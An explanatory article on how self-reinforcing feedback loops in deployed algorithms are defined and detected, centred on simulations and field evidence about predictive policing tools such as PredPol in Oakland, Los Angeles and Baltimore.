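# How self-reinforcing feedback loops in deployed algorithms were discovered

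## What a self-reinforcing loop is and what it takes to prove one

Police forces, banks, hospitals and online platforms use algorithms to decide where to send a patrol, whom to lend to, how to treat a patient or which video to show next. Most of these algorithms use past records, and new records keep coming in once the system is in use. A feedback loop arises when a system's output changes the world, or the record of it, and that change returns to the system as input. For example, when a forecast sends more police to a district, more officers are there to record crime, and a lender never finds out whether the borrowers it rejected would have repaid. The known and suspected cases come from policing, credit, recommendation, content moderation and language models, and they differ greatly in how people discovered them and how long that took.

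A video platform's software predicts how long visitors will watch each video and puts the videos with high predictions near the top of the page. Visitors tend to watch what is near the top, so when the platform retrains the software, fitting it again to the newest viewing records, it predicts even longer viewing times for the promoted videos. This loop is self-reinforcing because each round pushes the next output further in the same direction. A traffic app can produce the opposite. If it reports that a side road is clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it, so the next report is worse. This loop is self-negating because each round pushes the output back. Both examples come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the theory. Engineers call the two kinds positive and negative feedback, but the plainer names are safer because other writers use "negative"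 for any loop with bad consequences, as Pagan, Baumann and colleagues point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023).

A simple model of the video case in Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) puts numbers on the difference. With ordinary least-squares fitting, each retraining turns the current prediction $f_t$ into

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t,$$

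where $\alpha f^*$ is the part of the viewing time that does not depend on the software (the video's quality, say) and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. Suppose quality alone would earn a video 10 minutes of viewing, and each predicted minute adds half a minute through better placement, so $\beta = 0.5$. The software first predicts 10, visitors watch 15, the retrained software predicts 15, visitors watch 17.5, and the numbers climb toward 20. With $\beta = -0.5$ the predictions run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7. With $\beta$ at 1 or more they grow without limit, unless the platform penalises large predictions during retraining. Hardt proves that a suitable penalty makes the predictions settle on a multiple of the quality signal, however strong the feedback. So a self-reinforcing loop need not run away. The one in the example stops at 20 minutes; it's just that half of those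 minutes are the platform's own doing.

### The three links

A loop has three links: the output changes an action, the action changes the data, and the changed data change a later output. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case with all three. A hospital has few machines that oxygenate blood outside the body, so it refuses them to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The doctors withhold the machine, and the patient dies. The same happens to similar patients, so the new records contain fewer survivors from this group. When the hospital retrains the model in 2025, the predicted chance falls to 0%. The machines may have improved by then, but the records can't show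 it because nobody in this group gets one.

Without the retraining, the story is still a bad one, but it describes a self-fulfilling prophecy rather than a loop. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives four conditions for such a prophecy: people find the prediction credible, they act on it, the situation is sensitive to their actions, and the predicted outcome occurs. A model that is never updated can meet all four. Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, performative prediction, for any prediction that changes the outcome it predicts, whether toward the prediction or away from it. A performative prediction becomes a loop only if the changed outcome feeds back into the system.

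A model's predictions usually feed back into it through retraining, but a model whose formula never changes can also be in a loop if its predictions affect its live inputs. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a search engine that scores results as "newsy" partly by how many people click on them. The search engine features the newsy results, so more people click on them, which raises their scores again.

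Showing that new data changed a model's outputs also does not prove a loop. Outputs may drift with every retraining because the data changed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an ageing population, an example from Fybish and Susnjak's review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025). The model's earlier outputs may not have influenced the new data at all, because staff can ignore a score. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations.

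Partial evidence is tempting because a loop and a good forecast leave much the same traces. A lender's high-risk customers default more often than the others. Maybe the score raised their interest rate and the higher rate pushed them into default, or maybe they would have defaulted anyway. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that ordinary records cannot in general settle this, even if they include the scores. When the score is a fixed function of the applicant's traits, no two applicants have the same traits and different scores, so there is nothing to compare. They identify three ways out:

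- some randomness in the scores;
- scores that come in steps, so that nearly identical applicants land on different sides of a cut-off;
- a deployed model much more intricate than the natural relation between traits and outcomes.

All three work only if someone saved the predictions. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, want operators to also save the model version, the rule that turned the forecast into an action, the action itself and any human override. They note that even a complete log is not enough by itself to identify the action's effect.

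The most direct proof is an experiment. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between the prediction a system makes tomorrow and the one it would have made tomorrow had it published nothing today. Nobody can observe the second prediction, and correlating today's predictions with tomorrow's doesn't help, since the two are nearly always correlated, with or without feedback. Wager and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to each published prediction. Nothing else depends on this noise, so if the scores that were randomly raised today come out higher tomorrow, publishing them must have affected tomorrow's predictions. The fraction of the added noise that reappears in tomorrow's predictions is $\beta$. It measures feedback through every route, including ones the engineers never thought of, but doesn't reveal which route the feedback took.

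Wager and colleagues tried this on a classifier from a working search engine, shortly before its engineers tied it more closely to other systems. They created artificial feedback by writing about half a dozen rules that raised certain inputs after high predictions. They applied the rules to roughly 50,000 logged cases and recovered approximately the right curve. This is decent evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show whether the search engine itself had a loop.

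Hardt's model offers an easier test, at least in theory. In the video example, the predictions rose by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, and the ratio of the second increase to the first is exactly $\beta$. But this works only if nothing else changes. Hardt shows that if the audience's tastes are also changing, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback.

### Where a loop can run

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and sorted the loops into five types, based on which part of the decision process the decision feeds back into.

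Two of these affect which cases the system observes. In a sampling loop, the decision changes who turns up. Their example is a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers. Those users give up on it, so the new recordings come from native speakers and the software gets even worse for non-native speakers. In what they call an ML model loop, people still turn up, but the decision controls whose outcomes enter the training data. For example, a lender sees repayments only from customers it approved.

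An outcome loop changes the result itself before anyone records it. For example, a bank charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, the higher payments make default more likely, and any default goes into the data for the next model.

The remaining two types act on the person. In an individual loop, the person actually changes, as a reader's opinions may shift in response to a news recommender. In a feature loop, only the measured trait has to change, as a borrower's credit score may rise after a loan is repaid. Both have a variant that Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, in which people adapt on purpose to get a better decision. For example, an applicant may open several credit lines to improve a score without becoming better able to repay. The term is slightly unfair, because it also covers a student who studies harder to meet a college's published admission rule.

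Several types of loop can run at once, and lending can have all five, so a study that rules out one type doesn't rule out the others. Not all loops are harmful. Pagan and colleagues simulated each type in a toy recommender with 1,000 users. A sampling loop shrank one group from 504 users to 89, while a feature loop gradually corrected an initial underestimate of that group's interests, because each recommendation produced new, accurate information about them.

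### Selective labels

Loops that control which cases get observed depend on a problem older than machine learning. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave it its current name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In their example, bail, a defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge releases them, so court records don't show whether people who stayed in jail would have returned. Medicine has the same problem, called verification bias, because doctors run the definitive test on only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that literature back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

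Judges left gaps in the record long before any software did, but these selective labels form a loop only when a court fits a model to the released defendants and then uses the model to decide whom to release next. Even then, the error typically persists without growing. In a simulation of this type of loop by Pagan and colleagues, predictions for the group that seldom received the recommendation stayed poor for a long time and eventually recovered only because random noise occasionally led one of its members to receive it.

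### Why accuracy checks miss a loop

People usually check a model by comparing its predictions with recent outcomes. If the model is in a loop, its predictions helped produce those outcomes. In the video example, the software eventually predicts 20 minutes, visitors watch 20 minutes, and the measured error is zero. Retraining then changes nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this state performatively stable and compare it to an echo chamber, because the data the model produces contain no evidence against it, even if a different model would do better. A model can reach low error by learning what people are like or by steering them toward what it predicts, so low error alone doesn't show which happened.

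In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that this extends beyond one example. If the outcome responds continuously to a published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends this result, showing that accurate predictions are always possible no matter how predictions influence events, but that the accurate ones are often undesirable.

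A model's accuracy can even improve while its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped. They die sooner, the survival gap between the groups widens, and the model ranks patients by survival better than before. The paper also proves a general result for two groups of patients. Suppose a treatment benefits both groups and a hospital used to give it to everyone. If the hospital now gives it only to the group with the better predicted outcome, the other group does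 worse and the model's ranking accuracy cannot fall.

Self-negating loops, by contrast, make a useful model look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs that prevent the drop, so the warning is counted as a false alarm. A hospital that judged models only by their accuracy would keep the harmful cancer model and might well discard this one.

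Selective labels also leave gaps in the test data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing software for a microlender against its loan officers' past decisions. Repayment records showed who had been right when the software rejected applicants the officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants the software would have approved and the officers had rejected, because they never received loans.

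### Dates, delays and kinds of evidence

A case of a loop in a deployed system has up to four dates. First use is when the system's output begins to affect real decisions. First evidence is when somebody first has a result that points to a loop, even if they tell no one. Publication is when outsiders can read that result. Correction is when the operator changes the system because of it, which may never happen. The detection delay runs from first use to first evidence, and the publication delay from first evidence to publication. A result may cover only one or two links of the loop, so a date of first evidence means little without a note of which links the result covers.

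How long it takes to detect a loop depends partly on how often the system updates. In the intensive-care example, the hospital starts using the model in 2020 and retrains it in 2025, so nobody can observe the complete loop for five years. In a search classifier that recomputes its scores every day, a loop could be visible by the next morning. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a randomised test even earlier, during data labelling, before there is a model to deploy. The test would show whether predictions change outcomes, but not whether those outcomes feed back into the system, and in some settings it needs impractically many cases.

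For systems already in use, the evidence comes in these forms:

- Simulations run the three links on a computer, sometimes starting from real records, and show that a loop would follow from stated assumptions.
- Police records can show whether the data moved after a forecast came into use, and a field trial with random assignment can show whether the forecast moved them.
- In a natural experiment, a rule or accident outside the researchers' control treats similar people differently, almost as a random draw would, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the treatment.
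- A holdout is a randomly chosen set of cases or users that the operator keeps free of the system's decisions, which makes it possible to measure the system's effect and to see outcomes that selective labels hide.
- A company's internal research can use logs and experiments that no outsider has, and can follow a change in the system through to users' behaviour and back.
- Outside audits of recommenders often rely on test accounts, automated accounts that follow a script, which show how the recommendations respond to behaviour but not how real people respond to the recommendations.
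- Appeals against content moderation bring wrongful removals to light, while threshold studies compare cases just above and just below the score at which a system acts.
- Incident reports on language models can establish that an episode happened and in what order, but seldom how common such episodes are.

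## Simulations of predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that a police force can send patrols there. The best-known evidence that such forecasts can reinforce themselves comes from computer simulations, many of which model one American product, PredPol. Outsiders could simulate PredPol because its developers had published the formula in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), which also reports a field trial in Los Angeles.

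### How PredPol scores a map cell

PredPol divides a city into small square cells and estimates each day how much crime to expect in each one. The method comes from earthquake research. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The score of cell $n$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_n^i)}.$$

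Here $\mu_n$ is the cell's background rate, and the sum adds a boost for each crime recorded in that cell at an earlier time $t_n^i$. A new crime immediately raises the score by $\theta\omega$, and the boost then fades at a rate set by $\omega$. Over time, the boost adds up to $\theta$ expected crimes.

Suppose a quiet cell has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, with $\theta = 0.3$ and $\omega = 0.1$. One recorded burglary raises its score from 0.01 to 0.04, which puts it ahead of cells with three times its background rate. The boost halves about every seven days. If police keep recording incidents there, the background rate rises too, because the software estimates it from the same records.

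The formula has no term for where the police were. An incident that an officer came across on patrol raises the score as much as one that a victim phoned in. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) call the first kind discovered incidents and the second kind reported incidents. They point out that PredPol predicts where incidents will enter the records, which may not be where crime happens. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sent the patrols.

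### Oakland

In October 2016 Kristian Lum, a statistician at the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), and William Isaac, then a doctoral student in political science, published *To Predict and Serve?*, a simulation of PredPol in Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's formula on the city's police records of drug crime, forecasting each day of 2011 from the previous six months. They chose drug crime because there is information about it that doesn't come from the police. They used a national health survey and a synthetic population built on census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-by-150-metre cell.

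Estimated drug use was spread across the city, roughly in line with population, while the police records clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents are poor and not white. The forecasts followed the police records. Isaac (2018) reports in his dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, that Black residents would have faced targeted patrols at about twice the white rate, and people of other races at about one and a half times the white rate.

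This result shows that a skew in the police records passed straight into the forecasts. It is often cited as evidence of a feedback loop, but the simulation that produced it had no loop. Isaac and Lum used the records as they stood, so the forecasts had no effect on the data.

They then ran the simulation again with a feedback loop. Each day, every targeted cell had a 20% chance of an extra discovered crime, which was added to the records used for later forecasts. The predicted rate in the targeted cells, relative to the rest of the city, rose well above its level in the original run, so the forecasts increasingly supported the software's earlier choices of where to send police. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that this result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. But Isaac and Lum assumed the 20% figure rather than measuring it, and the result depends on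 it.

The estimates of drug use matter for the other result, about race. Their obvious weakness is that people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG replies that research shows most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. That makes home addresses a reasonable but rough proxy for where people use drugs.

Oakland never used PredPol, so it has no date of first use from which to count a detection delay. According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, a later article by Isaac and Lum, the city budgeted $158,400 for the software over two years, but the police cancelled the purchase after an internal committee found no credible evidence that it reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods. Dozens of other American cities were already using it when the study came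 out, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Isaac and Lum say they could do the work only because the developers had published the algorithm. The method didn't require a deployment, so anyone with the algorithm and a set of police records could have run the same test before any police force used the software.

### The urn model

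A simulation of one city can't show whether the result comes from the city, the details of PredPol or something more basic. Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to two districts and one officer. Their model is an urn, a standard device in probability theory, containing one ball for each recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added. In this first version, nobody reports crimes, and the officer discovers crime at the true rate in whichever district they visit.

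Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The officer goes to A with probability $A/(A+B)$, so on an average day A gains $\lambda_A A/(A+B)$ balls and B gains $\lambda_B B/(A+B)$. If we ignore chance and treat the growth as smooth, dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{dA}{dB} = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}\cdot\frac{A}{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{A_0} = \left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B},$$

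where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting numbers. The district with more crime gains twice over, because the officer finds more there per visit and, as a result, visits more often.

Two hypothetical districts, A and B, start with 10 recorded incidents each and have discovery rates of 0.6 and 0.4. District A has 60% of the crime, so it should get 60% of the patrols by the standard Ensign and colleagues adopt. If $A$ and $B$ are the recorded incidents in each district as patrols continue, then $A/10 = (B/10)^{1.5}$, where the exponent is the ratio of the discovery rates. The number of days can be calculated from the number of visits needed to discover the new incidents.

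| Day | Incidents in A | Incidents in B | A's share of patrols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 71 | 34 | 23 | 60% |
| 192 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,425 | 640 | 160 | 80% |

An auditor who compared patrols with true crime rates on day 71 would have found a perfect match, but district A's share of patrols keeps rising after that. Ensign and colleagues prove, using a theorem about urns by Renlund, that A eventually gets all the patrols. The district with more crime gets them all however small the difference in crime rates, even if the rates are 11% and 10%.

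The theorem describes a limit, though, which can take a very long time to approach. In the smooth approximation, with those two rates and 10 incidents each at the start, the busier district needs more than a million years to reach an 80% share. No police force will reach the limit with an urn that keeps every ball. But PredPol uses only recent data, and dropping old data makes the shift much faster because new discoveries then carry more weight relative to old ones. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn from which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day. With that change, the 0.6 and 0.4 example reaches 80% in about nine months instead of nearly four years.

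If the two districts have the same crime rate, their shares don't change on average, but nothing corrects an imbalance either. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 10 balls each, the share settles between roughly 39% and 61% about two times out of three. With one ball each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 80 and 20, it settles around 80%, so if the police used to watch one district four times as closely as the other, they will probably continue to, even though it has no more crime. An officer who chose a district by tossing a fair coin each morning would learn that the crime rates are the same, which an officer who follows the records never does.

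### Reported incidents and the vendor's objection

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected to the Oakland study when it came out. He told Mic that the company did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, and that it used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft. If he was right, most of PredPol's data came from victims, who call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby.

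The urn model can show how much this helps. Suppose that residents of both districts also report crime every day, at the true rates, and that reported and discovered incidents each get half the weight. If $s$ is A's share of the patrols, A gains $0.3s + 0.3$ a day on average and B gains $0.2(1-s) + 0.2$. The share stops moving when A's share of the new records equals its share of the old ones:

$$s = \frac{0.3s + 0.3}{0.1s + 0.7}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \sqrt{7} - 2 \approx 0.646.$$

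The runaway feedback stops because District B can no longer drop out of the records. Its residents keep calling even when no officer comes. But patrols still skew the records slightly, and A ends up with 64.6% of the patrols instead of 60%. If reported incidents get only a tenth of the weight, A's share settles at 84%. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports weaken the feedback without removing it. They find that the error nearly disappears only if discovered incidents count for little, or if the crime rates are either close together or so far apart that one district has nearly all the crime. They add that a forecast is most useful when the rates differ.

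So MacDonald's objection somewhat weakens the claim of a runaway feedback loop, because an excess of under five percentage points is a much smaller problem than one district getting every patrol.

Isaac and Lum replied that their Oakland data resembled PredPol's own because they were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. They said they had chosen drug crime only because the health survey gave them something to compare it with. They added that the company had not always avoided predicting drug crime. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the software predicted several kinds of crime, including drug crime. A team led by a PredPol co-founder later won prizes in a federal forecasting contest that had a "street crime" category that included drugs.

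Their most general reply is that reports are skewed too, since some communities call the police less than others. This is right, but it describes a fixed bias rather than a loop. A simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues shows the difference. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: forecasts trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people report less, even though the simulation included no patrols.

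Crime reports can be part of a loop only if policing affects how often people make them, and there is some evidence that it does. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities by Levitt (1998), in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which people reported household larcenies. Police can also reduce reporting. Another study he cites estimates that Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Neither study involves a forecast, and Levitt's effect is small. A loop through reports is possible, but it looks much weaker than one through crimes that police discover themselves.

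### A correction

Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair. When the officer discovers a crime, they draw a second ball and add the incident to the urn only if the two balls have different colours. In the earlier example, when A has 80% of the patrols, the officer discovers 0.48 crimes a day in A and 0.08 in B. The filter discards 80% of the incidents discovered in A and 20% of those discovered in B, leaving 0.096 and 0.064, a ratio of exactly 60 to 40. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. The filter doesn't apply to reported incidents, since they don't depend on the patrols.

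The filter works on the incoming data, so a police force could use it without changing the vendor's software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the PredPol code that Isaac and Lum had used, simulating crime in pairs of Oakland districts from the estimates of drug use. In one pair, the district with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Without the filter, its share varied widely between runs and did not settle at that figure within a simulated year, even with many reported incidents added. With the filter, its share fluctuated around the correct value.

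The repair depends on two conditions. First, the officer's destination has to be partly random, with known odds. If police always patrol the cells with the highest scores, they discover nothing elsewhere, and reweighting cannot recover incidents that nobody recorded. Second, the rate of discovery has to track the true crime rate. If drug deals happen on street corners in one district and behind closed doors in the other, the filter will reproduce the difference in visibility. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might stop working without this second assumption.

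### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulations

The European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) tested what happens when these assumptions change. Its 2022 report *Bias in Algorithms* describes two simulations of imaginary cities, with some settings taken from real crime statistics. In both, the police record only a third of all crime, and a patrol makes them five times as likely to detect an incident.

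In one FRA simulation, two districts had the same crime rate, but 80% of the patrols started in district 2. When the police split their patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 80 to 20, much as the urn model predicts for equal rates. FRA then replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning classifier, and after about 40 weeks every patrol was in district 2. Even when the patrols started out evenly divided, the classifier eventually sent them all to one district. Chance decided which one, and each district ended up with all the patrols in five of the ten runs. Some runs took 75 weeks, and one took more than 400. A feedback loop can therefore run away even when crime rates are equal, if the forecasting method exaggerates small random differences in the data.

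FRA also varied how much crime residents report and how visible crime is. If the true crime rates in two districts are close, but people in the district with less crime report it more than twice as often, most patrols go to that district. Without any reports, patrols can all end up where crime is easiest to see, even if less crime happens there.

The other simulation applies an earthquake model like PredPol's to 25 neighbourhoods with the same amount of crime. Five of them start with 50% more recorded crime than the rest. The police concentrate on the five neighbourhoods with the highest scores. After a simulated year, the estimates for those five had risen and the others had fallen. Estimates also drifted away from the truth even when the historical records were perfectly accurate. Cleaning up old data would not have prevented this loop, because the patrols create new skewed data from the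 first day.

It's less clear that the forecasting formula is to blame. If a force always concentrates on five neighbourhoods out of 25, some will get extra patrols, and therefore extra records, even when all 25 are equal. Semsar and colleagues argue that in a similar simulation by Chapman and colleagues (2022), which sent police to the ten regions with the highest scores, the concentration could have come from the shortage of officers as easily as from the model. However, Chapman and colleagues did run a useful check in which they cut the feedback in a city with random crime, and no hot spots formed.

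FRA found that regularisation, which limits extreme predictions, reduced the runaway feedback. This fits Hardt's result on penalties during retraining. FRA warns that the strength of the limit needs care, because too strong a limit makes the forecast useless.

### Baltimore

Lum and Isaac's result led many people to expect that feedback loops in predictive policing would always work against Black neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues tested this on Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. They replayed real crime records over 300 simulated days from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance. Detected crimes went into the next day's data.

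Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that smooths past crimes into a density map and sends officers to the peaks. One version of the density map used a month of records, and the other used a longer history, starting with a year. They ran each of eight settings 20 times: 40 or 400 officers, with or without public reports, and all types of crime or only aggravated assault.

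When the data included only aggravated assaults, PredPol shifted patrols toward Black neighbourhoods over time. Using all crimes shifted them toward white neighbourhoods in most settings. Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly white, were among the places that most often received more than their share. Despite the shift toward white neighbourhoods, Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations.

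The trends may also reflect changes in crime itself, since the simulation replays real crime. Semsar and colleagues mention the seasons and changes in police policy as possible reasons. The effect of feedback is easier to isolate in the Oakland simulation, because the run with extra discoveries can be compared with one that had none.

The simulations also compared PredPol with hot-spot policing based on two density maps, one using a month of crime history and the other a longer period. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them it had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and white neighbourhoods. But patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, compared with six with the one-month map and three with the longer one. By the last day, the map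 with the longer history was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that tried all three methods for a few weeks would probably choose PredPol, and might regret it a year later. Keeping hot-spot policing would not have avoided feedback either, because the crimes on its maps also depend on where the police have been looking.

### How much the assumptions decide

She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, looked for the assumptions that matter most. They ran 2,304 simulated histories of a hot-spot forecast under 105 combinations of settings, and measured how unequally the forecasts treated different districts. On average the measure rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The chance that police learn of a crime outside the hot spots, which She and colleagues varied between 20% and 50%, accounted for 69% of the variation in how much the inequality grew. The chance of discovery inside the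 hot spots, which they varied between 80% and 100%, accounted for about 5%. What the police miss elsewhere mattered far more than what they find where they go. (The exact percentages depend on the ranges that She and colleagues chose.)

But the simulations assume this number. FRA made detection five times as likely with a patrol, Semsar and colleagues gave each officer a 50% chance of detecting a crime, and Isaac and Lum used the 20% chance of an extra crime. These guesses are all plausible, but the value for another city or type of crime could make the loop too weak to notice.

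All of these simulations also leave out deterrence, which is the main reason for sending a patrol. If patrols prevent crime, a high forecast leads to fewer incidents and then to a lower forecast, which is a self-negating loop. Both effects could operate in the same cell, with extra discoveries raising the score and deterrence lowering it, and it would take real data to find out which is stronger. The balance may well differ between burglary, which victims usually report, and drug possession, which is recorded mostly when an officer finds it.

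In the simulations, officers also go wherever crime is forecast. FRA stresses that in a real police force, people interpret the predictions and may overrule them.

The simulations test only the last of the three links. Isaac and Lum ran the formula that PredPol's developers had published and showed that extra records in targeted cells raise later forecasts for those cells. That is solid evidence about the formula, and together with the urn model it establishes that a loop is possible even if no officer is prejudiced. The other two links, that forecasts move patrols and that patrols change the records, were assumptions. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that examined leaked PredPol forecasts, noted that the Oakland study had not involved any actual predictions. Simulations cannot show whether the loop ever ran in a real city, because that depends on what officers did with the forecasts and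 what they wrote down afterwards.

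## Police records and a field trial

Evidence of how officers responded to crime forecasts comes from police arrest logs, dispatch logs and copies of the forecasts, and from a field trial in Los Angeles that assigned patrol maps at random. The evidence is patchy, and most of it covers only one or two of the three links in the feedback loop.

### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) tested the forecasting method behind PredPol. Each day, the algorithm and a police analyst separately produced maps of 20 boxes, 500 feet on a side, where they predicted the most crime. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random. They knew the boxes were supposed to be high-risk, but not who or what had picked them, and they patrolled the boxes when they had spare time.

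The trial's original purpose was to measure crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests on the same days. The paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company at the time of publication.

The software made little difference to the total number of arrests in each division. Totals were about the same on the algorithm's days and the analyst's days in Foothill and North Hollywood, and slightly lower on the algorithm's days in Southwest. But officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analyst's, and the difference was statistically significant in all three divisions.

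There are two ways to explain the doubling. The map may have drawn officers into the boxes, where they found people to arrest. Or the algorithm may have picked busier places, where officers would have made more arrests with any map or none. Brantingham and colleagues favour the second explanation, because arrests were no higher relative to the crime recorded in the boxes:

| Division | Dates | Days with analyst's map | Days with algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
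| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | Nov 2011 – Apr 2012 | 62 | 62 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Mar – Sep 2012 | 82 | 70 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | May 2012 – Jan 2013 | 117 | 117 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the Foothill difference is statistically significant, and there the algorithm's boxes had fewer arrests per crime.

This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm found places with more recorded crime. It's weaker evidence that the map had no effect on arrests, because dividing by recorded crime can hide such an effect. When an officer on patrol comes across an offence and writes it up, the arrest count rises by one and the crime count may rise too. The ratio of arrests to recorded crimes can then stay flat even if the patrol produced both entries.

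The trial made a cleaner comparison possible, because both maps were produced every day even though officers received only one. Researchers should be able to compare arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had its map with arrests in its boxes on days when they had the analyst's map. The algorithm would have picked the boxes in both cases, and only the officers' instructions would differ. Any gap would be the effect of the forecast on arrests, which covers the first two links together. Brantingham and colleagues don't report this comparison.

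Even a large gap wouldn't have completed the loop, because the algorithm didn't use arrests. Its inputs were burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which the police mostly learn about from victims. An arrest for drug possession in a box therefore didn't change the next week's forecast. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a loop through reported crime is possible, but they expect it to pull patrols toward places where residents call the police.

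The trial also gives a rough estimate of how patrols affected the data the algorithm did use. With average patrol time in the boxes, crime was 7.4% lower on the algorithm's days and 3.5% lower on the analyst's. The 3.5% drop was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two. If the 7.4% drop is real, the feedback was self-negating, because the patrols reduced the counts that had led the algorithm to send them.

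A slower feedback loop could have gone undetected in the trial. Each division switched at random between the algorithm's and the analyst's maps from day to day, so both maps relied on the same crime record. If patrols had gradually skewed that record, the skew would have affected the analyst's days as much as the algorithm's, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Detecting such a loop would take a trial that randomised whole areas and kept some of them free of forecasts for months.

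The same limitation applies to the result on race. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions ($p = 0.70$) or inside the boxes ($p = 0.40$). But they compared the software with a human analyst who used the department's existing methods and data. If both maps had inherited the same bias from old records, the test would have found no difference. They acknowledge that the study can't show whether arrests in general were biased to begin with. They also warn that the result might not hold for software that uses arrests or discretionary offences as inputs.

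### The argument over the arrests

Isaac, who had helped run the Oakland simulation, criticised the paper in his dissertation the same year. One of his objections was that most of the arrests during the trial were unrelated to the crimes in the forecast. In Foothill, about 41% were for what he classes as quality-of-life offences, such as loitering and drug possession, and under 11% were for property crimes. This is a fair complaint about a test of bias. But it also means that the discretionary arrests critics worry about could not feed back into the forecasts, because the algorithm never received them.

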